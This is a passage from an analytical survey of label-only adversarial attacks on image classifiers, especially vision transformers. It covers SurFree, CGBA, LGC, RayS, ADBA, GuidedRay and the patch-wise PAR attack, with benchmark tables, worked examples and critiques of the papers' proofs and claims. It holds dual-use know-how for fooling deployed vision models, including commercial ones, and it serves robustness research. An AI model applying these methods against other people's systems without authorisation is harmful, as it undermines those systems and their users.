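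| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |

QEBA overtook SurFree in average size after about 3,750 queries, and by 10,000 it had reached 2.09 against SurFree's 2.72.

SurFree's early lead probably comes partly from its search space, not from the circle alone. On a flat boundary, $T$ perpendicular directions give a squared cosine with the normal of about $T/d$. Estimating the normal from $n$ labels gives about $0.64\,n/d$, and SurFree needs several queries per direction, so it should be slower when both methods search the same space. But SurFree drew its noise from wave patterns within 8 × 8 blocks and made the noise stronger where the original image has more detail. With these choices, the average perturbation size after 1,000 queries was 10.2, compared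 with 17.2 when SurFree searched all pixels equally. When SurFree used low frequencies of the whole image, as QEBA does, its lead lasted only about 800 queries.

Label-only attacks reuse older basic techniques: bisection to the boundary, gradient estimation and searching a smaller space. Maho and colleagues trace these to attacks on digital watermark detectors, a literature that began in 1997.

### CGBA: the same curve in a better plane

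*CGBA* (2023) searches along a semicircle, as SurFree does, but first estimates the boundary's normal. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) explains that SurFree searches in a random plane, while CGBA searches in the plane that contains the current picture and the estimated normal.

CGBA tests points at 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on, each time halving the remaining angle to the original, until the model returns the original label. It then bisects the arc between that point and the current picture to find the boundary. The arc runs from a misclassified picture to the original, so it must cross the boundary, however curved the boundary is. No point on the arc is farther from the original than the current picture is, so the perturbation can't grow. If the boundary were flat and the normal exact, a single arc would lead to the nearest point on the boundary.

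For targeted attacks, CGBA can also compare several pictures of the target class and start from the one whose boundary point is nearest. This requires extra queries at the beginning.

### Latent Geometric Chords

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, moved CGBA's search into the compressed space of an autoencoder. An encoder $E$ turns the original picture into a short code $z_0=E(x)$, and a decoder $G$ turns codes back into pictures. Their attack, LGC, follows semicircles in the space of codes and queries the model with

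$$x'=x+G(z)-G(z_0)$$

LGC adds only the difference between two decoded pictures to the original. Decoding a code directly would give a blurred picture, but most of the blur cancels out in the difference.

Khine and colleagues argue that this raises the number of dimensions available to the search from the code's $k$ to as many as $2k$. But their theorem covers differences between any two decoded pictures, and $z_0$ is fixed during an attack on one picture. The possible perturbations are then the decoder's outputs shifted by a constant, which have at most $k$ dimensions. CGBA's guarantee that the perturbation can't grow applies here only to the distance between codes, so the distance between pictures may increase.

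They tested the attacks on 200 pictures, or pairs of pictures for targeted attacks. These are the average $L_2$ sizes on a ViT:

| Attack on a ViT | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 45.4 | 4.3 | 83.4 | 65.0 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 28.6 | 4.6 | 52.2 | 10.7 |
| CGBA | 13.2 | 1.7 | 60.5 | 13.7 |
| LGC | 11.0 | 3.1 | 44.2 | 6.3 |

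In untargeted attacks, LGC was ahead at first, but CGBA had caught up by 2,500 queries, as one would expect with a restricted search space. CGBA also used a reduced set of frequencies, so its lead over HopSkipJumpAttack doesn't come from the semicircle alone.

LGC's larger advantage in targeted attacks is harder to interpret. If the code made from the target-class image doesn't produce the target class, Khine and colleagues adjust it with up to 50 gradient steps on a classification loss. They don't specify which model supplies that loss. If it is the model under attack, the attack starts with information that an attacker who sees only labels wouldn't have.

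In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, CGBA's average perturbation only fell from 88.5 after 1,000 queries to 77.9 after 10,000, while HopSkipJumpAttack's reached 21.6. CGBA works on the ViT, so its settings may have been unsuitable for ResNet-50. LGC's large lead over CGBA on that network is therefore weak evidence that LGC is the better attack.

Khine and colleagues put more weight on visual quality than on $L_2$ size. After 10,000 queries to the ViT, LGC's images from untargeted attacks scored 0.996 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. This was slightly higher than CGBA's 0.993.

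### RayS: flipping signs in groups

When the perturbation's $L_\infty$ norm is limited, the attacker can simplify the search by changing every input value by the same amount $r$, up or down. A direction is then a list of signs $s\in\{-1,+1\}^d$, and the attacker looks for the list that reaches a wrong label at the smallest $r$. The best perturbation for a linear classifier always has this form, but for a neural network the form is only an approximation.

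RayS, which Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu introduced in 2020, starts with a plus sign for every pixel value. It divides the list of signs into two equal blocks and flips the signs in one block at a time, keeping a flip if it shortens the distance to the boundary. It then repeats this with four blocks, eight and so on. The method works better when neighbouring pixels should change in the same direction, because one flip can correct all of them.

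Suppose a picture has eight values, and the label changes when

$$3\delta_1+2\delta_2+2\delta_3-\delta_4-2\delta_5-3\delta_6+3\delta_7+3\delta_8\ge 0.7$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$. With eight plus signs the coefficients add up to 7, so the boundary lies at $r=0.7/7=0.1$. RayS first flips each half of the list. Flipping values 1 to 4 makes the sum −5, so the label never changes in that direction. Flipping values 5 to 8 makes it 5, which moves the boundary out to 0.14. RayS rejects both flips and goes on to four blocks of two values each:

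| Flip tested | Sum with signs | Boundary at $r$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values 1 and 2 | −3 | none | reject |
| Values 3 and 4 | 5 | 0.14 | reject |
| Values 5 and 6 | 17 | 0.041 | keep |
| Values 7 and 8 | 5 | 0.14 | reject |

The last row starts from the direction that RayS kept in the row above. After this round the signs are + + + + − − + +. The sign of value 4 is still wrong, because value 3 outweighed it when RayS flipped both together. In the next round RayS can flip value 4 alone, which brings the distance to its minimum of 0.037.

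RayS tests each new direction with one query at the current best distance. If the model still gives the correct label, the new direction is no better and RayS moves on. Otherwise it bisects to find the new distance, which takes about seven more queries in this example for a precision of 0.001. The whole round takes about 11 queries.

Liu and colleagues argue in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that such flips gradually recover the sign of the gradient. Their attack, DPAttack, replaces both the all-plus start and the equal blocks.

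### ADBA: comparing two directions at one distance

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this bisection. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both new directions at the same distance. If only one direction gives a wrong label, that direction is better. If neither does at the current best distance, ADBA keeps the old direction. If both do, it tries a shorter distance, and if neither gives a wrong label there, it tries a distance between the two.

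If ADBA starts the same four-block round with eight plus signs and a recorded distance of 0.1, it rejects the flips of values 1–2 and 3–4 with two queries. With two more, it finds that the label is wrong at 0.1 when it flips values 5 and 6, but not when it flips values 7 and 8. ADBA makes the same change as RayS with 4 queries instead of 11, but it still records the distance as 0.1 because it hasn't tested a shorter distance.

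This can lead to mistakes. Suppose ADBA next compares flipping value 1 alone with flipping value 2 alone. Their boundaries are at 0.064 and 0.054, both below the recorded 0.1, and ADBA eventually chooses value 2. The true distance then grows from 0.041 to 0.054. Wang and colleagues tested a version that also compares the winner with the previous direction. On a ViT, this raised the average number of queries from 768 to 909, so the checks used more queries than they saved by preventing mistakes.

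The best distance for a comparison is one that separates the two directions as often as possible. If a fraction $a$ of directions have their boundary within that distance, and the two directions are independent, the chance that exactly one gives a wrong label is

$$2a(1-a)\le\tfrac12$$

The maximum is at $a=1/2$, the median. A comparison then takes two attempts on average, or four queries. Plain ADBA uses the midpoint, while a variant called ADBA-md uses an estimate of the median from earlier measurements on ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues assume that both directions follow the same distribution and cite a statistical test with a p-value below 0.000001 as support, but such a low value is evidence that the distributions differ. The mistake matters little in practice because the attack works with a rough estimate of the median.

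They attacked 1,000 pictures on ViT-B/32, a ViT with 32 × 32 patches, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries:

| Attack on ViT-B/32 | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 18.8% | 997 | 422 |
| Sign-OPT | 30.8% | 3,499 | 1,969 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,005 | 414 |
| ADBA | 98.8% | 768 | 221 |
| ADBA-md | 99.8% | 652 | 202 |

HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT mostly failed, although both can find small $L_2$ perturbations on ViTs. According to Wang and colleagues, ADBA uses four queries per comparison and a full bisection uses about ten, but ADBA-md reduced the average number of queries by only 35%. The reduction was not larger because RayS rejects many flips without any bisection, and ADBA sometimes needs more rounds because it gains less in each.

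These attacks choose their blocks without regard to a ViT's patches. PyTorch, which Wang and colleagues used, normally stores an image one colour channel at a time, row by row, so a block is a horizontal strip of one colour. At about 3.5 queries per round, the median ADBA-md attack ended while testing blocks of 2,352 values, or about ten rows of pixels. Such a strip crosses all seven patches in a row of ViT-B/32's grid. An attack can therefore succeed on a ViT with a median of about 200 labels without treating any patch separately.

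### GuidedRay: finding a start for targeted attacks

Starting with all plus signs works badly when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, because brightening a picture evenly rarely turns it into, say, a warplane. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, take the starting signs from a picture $x_a$ of the target class:

$$s=\operatorname{sign}(x_a-x)$$

The signs discard how much each value differs, so this direction may never reach the target class. GuidedRay therefore produces many candidate directions by rotating, cropping or recolouring $x_a$, or adding noise to it. It tests each direction with a single query, at the same $L_2$ distance from the original as the altered $x_a$. When the model returns the target label, GuidedRay bisects along that direction and continues with RayS's sign flips.

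Yuan and colleagues tested only CNNs, so it is unknown how much this start helps against a ViT. On DenseNet-121, a CNN trained on ImageNet, RayS found no direction that reached the target class for any of 1,000 pictures within 10,000 queries. GuidedRay found one for 42% of them with one picture of the target class, and for 75% with ten. With one target-class picture, 5,000 queries and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.2, GuidedRay's final success rate was 40.2%, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJumpAttack. That limit is very loose, since it allows changes of 51 steps on the 0–255 scale, which are easy to see.

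One of Yuan and colleagues' measurements is hard to reconcile with the others. The one-query test accepted 47.2% of directions taken from unaltered target-class pictures, but when they scanned 200 distances along such directions, only 10.1% reached the target class. The experiments may have differed in whether they clipped values to the valid range.

In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the new start made almost no difference. After 5,000 queries, the success rate was 93.9% for GuidedRay and 93.4% for RayS.

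### Fewest pixels or smallest area

A search that keeps changes that preserve the wrong label can also minimise other quantities. SparseEvo minimises the number of altered pixels. It combines the original image with one that the model already assigns to another class, using a mask to select which pixels come from each image. It keeps a population of masks, recombines them and removes pixels from them, and favours masks that preserve the wrong label while changing less of the original.

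DevoPatch copies a single rectangle from a picture of another class into the original, and evolves the position of the rectangle's corners to minimise its area. As in the score-based sparse attacks, the altered pixels can change by any amount.

### How a search gets stuck

All these searches can stop at a perturbation that no small change improves, even though a much smaller one exists elsewhere. Suppose an attacker can change only two pixel values, so each perturbation is a pair of numbers and the original image is at (0, 0). The model outputs "lynx" wherever the first change is at least 5. Elsewhere, it outputs "fox" if the second change is −2 or lower, and the original label otherwise.

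A search that starts at (6, 3) bisects to the boundary at (5, 2.5), which is 5.6 from the original. It then slides along the boundary to (5, 0), at a distance of 5. The circle of radius 5 around the original touches the lynx region only at this point, so every short sideways move restores the original label. The nearest error is "fox" at (0, −2), 2 from the original. To reach the fox region without increasing the distance, the Boundary Attack would have to jump sideways by at least 2.04, or 41% of the current distance, but by then its steps are far shorter.

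SurFree could escape here because its test at −30° gives the point (3.75, −2.17), which the model labels "fox". This works only while its largest test angle is still above 26.6°. In a real image, the random plane would also have to pass through the other region, which is much less likely in 150,528 dimensions.

Real attacks show signs of the same problem. Ten runs of the Boundary Attack on one picture ended at two clearly different perturbations of similar size. Maho and colleagues noticed that QEBA's pictures often kept the label of the random starting picture, such as "stingray", and sometimes ended far from the best solution. In Khine and colleagues' targeted attacks on the ViT, the average size of Sign-OPT's perturbations after 10,000 queries was 65.0 but the median was 23.6, so some of its pictures must have remained very far from the originals.

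### What a found perturbation proves

If $D^*(x)$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label of $x$, any misclassified picture $x'$ proves that

$$D^*(x)\le\|x'-x\|$$

A failed search does not prove a lower bound on $D^*(x)$, because that would require ruling out every smaller perturbation, and an attack tests only a few thousand. When the same attack is used to compare two models, it therefore gives only an upper bound for each, and the model with the larger bound may be less robust.

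Khine and colleagues' results show how misleading such a comparison can be. Besides the ordinary ViT, they attacked one that its developers had trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. These are the median $L_2$ sizes after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks:

| Attack | Ordinary ViT | Adversarially trained ViT |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| CGBA | 1.4 | 1.3 |
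| LGC | 2.9 | 1.7 |

HopSkipJumpAttack needed a perturbation more than twice as large after the training, but LGC needed a smaller one. CGBA gives the tightest bounds for both models, and these are nearly equal, so the label-only results don't show which ViT is more robust. The results may differ between attacks because the training protects mainly against fine-grained noise, while CGBA and LGC search smoother patterns. The two models may also have been tested on different pictures, since each attack used only pictures that its target classified correctly.

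Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network so that its gradients are close to zero. This made a simple one-step gradient attack fail completely, which gave a false impression of robustness. The Boundary Attack still found adversarial examples, and their median $L_2$ perturbation was only 8% larger than on the undefended network for handwritten digits and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10.

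Most of the perturbations that the Boundary Attack found on two commercial Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities, were 100 to 300 times as strong per pixel value as those it had found on ImageNet networks. The Clarifai models were therefore harder for this attack, but smaller perturbations may exist. An evaluator can get a tighter upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation by running several attacks from several starting points and keeping the smallest result for each picture.

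## How sensitivity to noise differs between patches

The Boundary Attack's inward move shrinks the noise by the same fraction everywhere. If the wrong label depends on noise in only a few places, those places limit how far the attack can shrink the rest. Shi and colleagues therefore measured how much the wrong label depends on the noise in each patch. They argue that, for vision transformers, this dependence varies greatly between patches of the same picture, and built an attack, PAR, that removes noise patch by patch.

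### Measuring one patch

Let $x'$ be a noisy picture that the model misclassifies, with noise $z=x'-x$. Multiply the noise inside patch $p$ by a factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, leave the noise elsewhere alone, and call the result $z^{(p,\kappa)}$. The patch's sensitivity is the smallest factor at which the label is still wrong:

$$\operatorname{Sens}(p)=\min\{\kappa\in[0,1]:\ C(x+z^{(p,\kappa)})\ne y\}$$

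The value is 0 if the model still misclassifies the image after all the noise is removed from the patch, and 1 if even a slight reduction in that noise restores the correct label.

Shi and colleagues measured each patch's sensitivity to noise on ViT-Tiny, a small ViT with a 14 × 14 grid of patches. They added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to a picture until the model misclassified it. Then, for each patch, they used bisection to find how much of its noise they could remove before the correct label returned. Seven halvings locate this threshold to within 1%, so a full map takes 196 × 7 = 1,372 queries, which is too many for a step in an attack. Their heat maps show many patches where removing all the noise from that patch alone did not restore the correct label.

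Bisection finds the value in the definition only if the label changes just once as the noise shrinks. Suppose the label is wrong above 0.7, correct between 0.4 and 0.7, wrong again between 0.2 and 0.4, and correct below 0.2. The sensitivity is 0.2, but bisection tests 0.5, gets the correct label and ends at 0.7. Apart from rounding, its answer can only be too high, because it reports a noise level at which the model gave a wrong label. One extra query with the patch's noise fully removed would at least identify the patches whose true value is 0.

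The map also depends on how far the starting picture lies past the decision boundary. Let $m$ be the wrong class's lead over the correct one, and $c_p$ the part of that lead that comes from the noise in patch $p$. If these contributions simply add up, then

$$\operatorname{Sens}(p)=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{m}{c_p}\right)\quad\text{for } c_p>0$$

and the sensitivity is 0 for any patch whose noise doesn't help the wrong class. With a lead of 0.02, patches that contribute 0.10 and 0.04 have sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.5. With a lead of 0.05 they have 0.5 and 0, and with a lead of 0.12 both have 0, although the model and the contributions are the same.

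### Why a Boundary Attack step fails

Shi and colleagues' Proposition 1 connects sensitivity to wasted queries. Take two patches of equal size, $A$ and $B$, with $A$ the less sensitive. Let $s$ be a Boundary Attack step that brings back the correct label, and let $s_{-A}$ be the same step without its changes in patch $A$. The proposition states that

$$P\big(C(x'+s_{-A})\ne y\,\big|\,C(x'+s)=y\big)\;<\;P\big(C(x'+s_{-B})\ne y\,\big|\,C(x'+s)=y\big)$$

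In other words, undoing the step in the more sensitive patch is more likely to rescue it.

The proof assumes that the initial noise has the same distribution in every pixel. This is only roughly true, because the attack clips values to the valid range. A black pixel can only get brighter, so it loses about half of its noise.

The next premise, that a step changes each pixel's noise by a proportion drawn independently from one distribution, is only partly true. The sideways changes are almost independent, but the proportions also depend on how much noise each pixel already has, and a sensitivity map applies to one particular noisy picture. In that picture, the same change is proportionally 20 times as large for a value with noise of 0.01 as for one with noise of 0.2.

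The proof then counts a patch as responsible for the failure whenever at least one of its pixels keeps less noise than the patch's sensitivity requires. (The published inequality compares the share changed with the share that must remain; adding 1 corrects the error.) But sensitivity describes what happens when the noise shrinks across the whole patch at once, and one pixel out of 256 will rarely decide the label. Suppose the sideways move is a tenth of the distance to the original, which is Shi and colleagues' starting value. About 3% of values, or about 25 of the 768 in a patch, then keep less than 1% of their noise or have its sign reversed. By the proof's criterion, almost every patch with a sensitivity above 0.01 would make almost every step fail, yet the attack adjusts its moves so that about half of the sideways ones succeed.

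The conclusion then follows because a higher threshold is easier to violate, but it doesn't hold for every pair of patches, even in the simple additive model. Patch $A$ may strongly influence the label but have a sensitivity of 0 because its starting noise happens to favour the correct class. The sideways part of a step is at first about 33 times as long as the inward part, and it disturbs the lead most in patches that strongly influence the label. Undoing the step in $A$ can therefore be more likely to rescue the step than undoing it in a weak patch with a sensitivity of 0.5.

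A looser version is still plausible, because a patch needs some influence on the label to have a high sensitivity. Shi and colleagues compared one picture's sensitivity map with a map of the probabilities in the proposition, and the two broadly agreed. They describe those probabilities as the chance of crossing the sensitivity threshold. If they also calculated them that way, the two maps were bound to agree to some extent.

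### Patches do not act alone

A patch's sensitivity applies only while all the other patches keep their full noise. Suppose the wrong class leads by 0.05, and the noise in each of three patches contributes 0.03 to that lead. All three patches have a sensitivity of 0, but removing the noise from any two of them restores the correct label. The number of zeros in a map therefore overstates how much noise an attacker can remove.

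In this example the patches' effects still add up. In a transformer they need not. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) defines the interaction between two parts of a perturbation as the importance of one when the other is present, minus its importance when the other is absent. If $v$ is the wrong class's lead and only patches $a$ and $b$ contain noise, the interaction is

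$$I_{ab}=\big[v(a,b)-v(b)\big]-\big[v(a)-v(\varnothing)\big]$$

The interaction between patches is zero when the effects of their noise are additive. Attention tends to make it non-zero, because a token's attention weights must sum to 1. Take three tokens with equal scores, and so equal weights of 1/3. If noise raises the first token's score by 3, its weight becomes 0.91 and the others fall to 0.045. Noise in the other two patches then has about one-seventh as much effect in that step, but removing the first patch's noise would restore that effect. A sensitivity map can therefore become inaccurate once noise is removed from one patch.

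An attacker with access to the model's internals can push this to an extreme. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) attacked DETR, an object detector that uses attention. The adversarial patch directed the attention of all the query vectors to a single token, and the model no longer detected the remaining objects. Random noise is unlikely to redirect attention so completely, and how strongly it makes patches interact is unknown.

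### Why one patch can matter so little and so much

Shi and colleagues write that random noise in a single patch has little effect on a ViT's answer. Other researchers found that changing one patch is often enough to cause an error if the change is optimised with the model's gradients. Both can be true. A patch has 768 values, so a small random change has on average only about 3% of the effect of the best change of the same length.

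Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested both kinds of change on the same models. They trained a ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, a ViT of similar size, because they had found that training details alone can change robustness considerably. They then either corrupted randomly chosen patches with 15 kinds of natural damage at the highest severity, or optimised the contents of a few patches in up to 10,000 gradient steps. The table gives the share of pictures that each model misclassified, out of those that both had classified correctly:

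| Change | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 patches, natural corruption | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 96 patches, natural corruption | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| All 196 patches, natural corruption | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| 1 patch, optimised | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 patches, optimised | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| 4 patches, optimised | 100% | 87.2% |

The ViT was thus the more robust model against corruption but the less robust against optimised patches. Gu, Tresp and Qin attribute both results to attention, which can ignore a damaged patch but can also be drawn by an attacker to a chosen one. The largest gradient in the picture fell inside the optimised patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet-50, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance. MLP-Mixer, which cuts pictures into patches but has no attention, had an error rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet-50's. This suggests that cutting pictures into patches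 does not by itself explain the ViT's weakness to optimised patches, although MLP-Mixer differs from a ViT in other ways.

Alignment with the model's grid also mattered. Placing the optimised patch at a random position, where it could overlap several model patches, reduced DeiT-small's error rate from 61.5% to 47.9%. Moving a finished patch by one pixel made it almost useless, but it still worked on about 8% of images after a move of exactly 16 pixels to one side.

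### Patch-Fool and the token attacks

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, designed an attack around attention. It first picks the patch whose token receives the most attention in the fifth layer. With $a_{ij}^{(h)}$ as the weight that token $i$ gives token $j$ in the $h$-th of the layer's parallel attention comparisons, the score is

$$s_j=\sum_{h,i}a_{ij}^{(h)}$$

The attack then changes that patch's pixels, without a limit on size, to raise both the classification loss and the attention the patch receives in every layer. When the two aims conflict, the attack removes the conflicting part of the attention gradient. On DeiT-B, a larger model, attacking a single patch left 18.95% of 2,500 pictures correctly classified. This rose to 22.12% without the attention term, and to 24.76% when the patch was also chosen at random. Most of the damage therefore comes from ordinary gradient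 optimisation, and the attention techniques add a few percentage points. The attack was far weaker when the two losses were added without resolving conflicts, leaving 63.46% of pictures correctly classified.

Whether the ViT or the CNN did better depended on how concentrated the change was. These are the shares of pictures still classified correctly:

| Change optimised with gradients | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
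|---|---|---|
| One patch, no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| One patch, each value by at most 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One patch, each value by at most 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| One patch, each value by at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 0.5% of pixels, all in one patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of pixels, anywhere | 3.6% | 0.2% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that ViTs are less robust than CNNs to strong, dense changes within a patch and more robust to mild or scattered ones. The result for mild changes may depend on training, because they used the official ResNet weights rather than a ResNet trained like the ViT. When Gu, Tresp and Qin limited changes to 8/255 on one patch, the CNN was slightly more robust. Their attack fooled ResNet-50 on 2.9% of images and DeiT-small on 4.1%.

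The token attacks tell a similar story with less stable rankings. In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021), Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde reported that after an attack on a single token, ResNets kept up to about 30 percentage points more accuracy than transformers. The attack selects the patches with the largest gradients and changes their pixels without a limit. In a follow-up with 10,000 pictures, Joshi, Akula and colleagues, in *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, obtained these accuracies:

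| Model | No attack | One 16 × 16 token | 256 separate pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | 85.0% | 59.5% | 25.4% |
| DeiT3-Small | 81.5% | 21.3% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 38.3% | 9.0% |
| ResNet101-D | 82.1% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2-Base, a newer CNN | 86.7% | 64.5% | 44.8% |
| Swin-Base | 85.1% | 73.1% | 48.7% |

After an attack on one token, ViT-224 did better than both ResNets, which doesn't fit the text's claim that transformers are less robust than ResNet-101. The gap between the two ViTs in the table is larger than the gap between ViT-224 and any of the CNNs, so inferring a property of all ViTs from one set of weights is risky.

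The size of the altered squares mattered more consistently. When Joshi and colleagues attacked five squares smaller than a token, most transformers were at least as robust as the CNNs. As the squares approached 16 × 16 pixels, the plain ViTs became less robust than the CNNs. The researchers also trained Swin models that differed in how far the attention windows shift between layers, which controls how much different regions mix. With 16-pixel squares, accuracy was 33.5% without a shift, 42.5% with a shift of two, and 38.1% with a shift of three.

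Newer tests confirm that optimised patches remain effective and that their success depends strongly on how the model was trained. Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, applied patch techniques developed for CNNs to four ViTs that detect whether a picture shows a person. The success rate was 99.97% against a model based on DINO, which learned from unlabelled pictures, and 65.17% against one based on its successor, DINOv3. Against two Google ViTs with the same architecture but different pre-training, the rates were 40.04% and 66.40%. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined adversarial patches with natural noise and found models with global attention more robust than convolutional ones. A ranking of models based on optimised patches alone may therefore not apply to pictures that also contain natural noise.

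### Does sensitivity vary more in transformers?

Shi and colleagues' direct evidence for this claim is a comparison of ResNet-101 with a model called R26-S/32. On ResNet-101, only a few patches affected the wrong label when their noise was removed, while sensitivity varied widely between patches on R26-S/32. But *How to train your ViT?* (2021) describes R26-S/32's family as hybrids, in which a ResNet processes the picture and passes its output to a transformer. The ResNet's 26 convolutions mix neighbouring pixels before any token exists, so noise in one square of the picture can change several tokens. The ViT-Tiny maps do come from a pure ViT, but they show only that sensitivity can vary within a picture, not that it varies more than in a CNN.

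The starting pictures could also explain the difference. If a picture lay well past the boundary, its map should show few sensitive patches. In the ImageNet tests, the starting noise had a median $L_2$ size of 58.6 for ResNet-101 and 94.7 for R26-S/32. If the noise grew in equal steps, the last step was a larger share of the total for ResNet-101 and could have moved its pictures further past the boundary relative to the total noise.

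Experiments with optimised patches suggest the opposite. Gu, Tresp and Qin attacked each of the 196 positions separately and found similar error rates everywhere in the DeiT models, but higher rates near the centre in the ResNets. The difference remained when they tested the ResNet on pictures with objects in the corners and the DeiT on pictures with objects in the middle. These are averages over many pictures, though, so sensitivity could still differ greatly between patches within each picture.

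Fu and colleagues chose patches separately for each picture, so their results partly address this. Compared with choosing at random, choosing by gradient size lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 20.4% to 12.7%, while choosing by attention lowered DeiT-B's by less than three percentage points. Either the position of an optimised patch matters less in DeiT-B, or attention is a poor guide to the weak positions.

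A ViT's dependence on a few patches may be a result of training. *CODI* (2026), a method for training ViTs without labels, made models more accurate when either the patches with the most attention or random patches were hidden. *PatchGuard* (2025) sorted brain scans by how many tokens each token attends to in a ViT-Base. The model lost less accuracy under attack on scans where attention was spread more widely. This result is a correlation in a model for locating abnormalities, and the attack used gradients.

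None of these newer tests measures how much random noise must stay in each patch. A direct comparison would train a pure ViT and a CNN the same way, start every picture equally far past the boundary, and compare how much sensitivity varies between patches over many pictures. An attack that removes noise patch by patch can work even if sensitivity varies no more in the ViT than in the CNN, as long as it can remove the noise from enough patches together.

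## Removing noise patch by patch

Shi and colleagues' attack, Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR), replaces the full sensitivity map with a rougher test that needs fewer queries. PAR removes all the noise from one patch, queries the model, and keeps the change if the label is still wrong. It starts with large patches and moves to smaller ones where some of the noise has to stay.

### How the search works

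PAR finds its own starting picture and then works through it in rounds:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the original picture and query the model. Double the strength of the noise until the label is wrong.
2. Divide the picture into large search patches, 56 pixels wide for ImageNet. Record the $L_2$ size of the noise in each patch in a noise mask $M_N$. Fill a second mask, $M_S$, with ones.
3. Multiply the masks entry by entry, $M_Q=M_N\odot M_S$, and choose the patch with the highest product.
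4. Remove all the noise from that patch and query the model.
5. If the label is still wrong, keep the cleaner picture and set the patch's entry in $M_N$ to 0. If the correct label has returned, put the noise back and set the entry in $M_S$ to 0.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until every product is 0. Then halve the width of the patches, fill in both masks again and continue.

The search stops after the smallest patch size, 7 pixels for ImageNet, or when the query budget runs out. (The published pseudocode would stop just before the smallest size, but the reported query counts are possible only if PAR tested that size too.)

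Suppose a picture has four patches with noise of $L_2$ size 6, 5, 3 and 2. The total is $\sqrt{36+25+9+4}=8.60$. PAR can clear every patch except the second. After four queries it halves the patch width, which splits the second patch into parts with noise of 4, 2, 2 and 1. It can clear all of these except the first:

| Query | Noise in the tested patch | Label after removal | Total noise left |
|---|---|---|---|
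| 1 | 6 | wrong | 6.16 |
| 2 | 5 | correct, so PAR restores the noise | 6.16 |
| 3 | 3 | wrong | 5.39 |
| 4 | 2 | wrong | 5.00 |
| 5 | 4 | correct, so PAR restores the noise | 5.00 |
| 6 | 2 | wrong | 4.58 |
| 7 | 2 | wrong | 4.12 |
| 8 | 1 | wrong | 4.00 |

If PAR had started with the sixteen small patches, it would have needed sixteen queries to test them all.

Shi and colleagues call $M_S$ a sensitivity mask, but it records only whether a removal has failed. PAR therefore tests the patches in order of their noise, largest first. At the start, this order is a poor guide to which patches matter. A 56-pixel patch has 9,408 values, so the size of equally strong Gaussian noise differs by only about 0.7% between patches. Clipping has a larger effect because black or white areas lose about half of their squared noise, so PAR tends to test mid-tones first and very dark or bright areas last.

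### Why it can work without sensitive patches

Removing noise patch by patch can help even if the model gives every patch the same weight. By chance, random noise favours the wrong class in some patches and the correct class in others, and removing it from the latter makes the wrong label more secure.

In an example with four equally noisy patches, the noise in each patch changes the wrong class's lead by +0.03, +0.02, −0.01 and −0.02, respectively. The wrong class trails by 0.015 without any noise, so it leads by 0.005 with all the noise. An attack that shrinks the noise evenly has to keep 75% of it. If PAR tests the patches in the order given, it has to keep the noise in the first two and removes it from the last two, which leaves 71% of the original $L_2$ size. In the reverse order, it removes the noise from three patches and leaves 50%.

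The order matters because PAR doesn't retry a failed patch at the same size. In the first case, it could have cleared the second patch after the last two, but it moves on to smaller patches instead. It also never puts noise back into a patch it has cleared, so an early choice can block a better one later.

PAR doesn't use the ViT's own patches either. Shi and colleagues assumed that an attacker wouldn't know their size. Search patches of 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels line up with a 16-pixel grid only every 112 pixels. A 56-pixel search patch contains nine complete model patches, a 28-pixel one contains one, and the smaller ones contain none. Widths of 32, 16 and 8 pixels would fit the grid, but they didn't test these on ViTs, so their results don't establish whether matching the model's patches makes the attack more efficient.

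### Results on ImageNet

Shi and colleagues tested PAR both on its own and as a starting point for seven other label-only attacks, using pictures that all their models classified correctly. On ViT-S/16, a small ViT with 16-pixel patches, the starting noise had a median $L_2$ size of 96.25, and PAR reduced it to 15.10. On ResNet-101, PAR reduced the median from 58.60 to 9.19. The table gives the median sizes for the other attacks, with and without PAR:

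| Attack | ViT-S/16, alone | ViT-S/16, after PAR | ResNet-101, alone | ResNet-101, after PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 21.52 | 11.09 | 16.25 | 7.29 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 13.86 | 8.83 | 9.00 | 4.89 |
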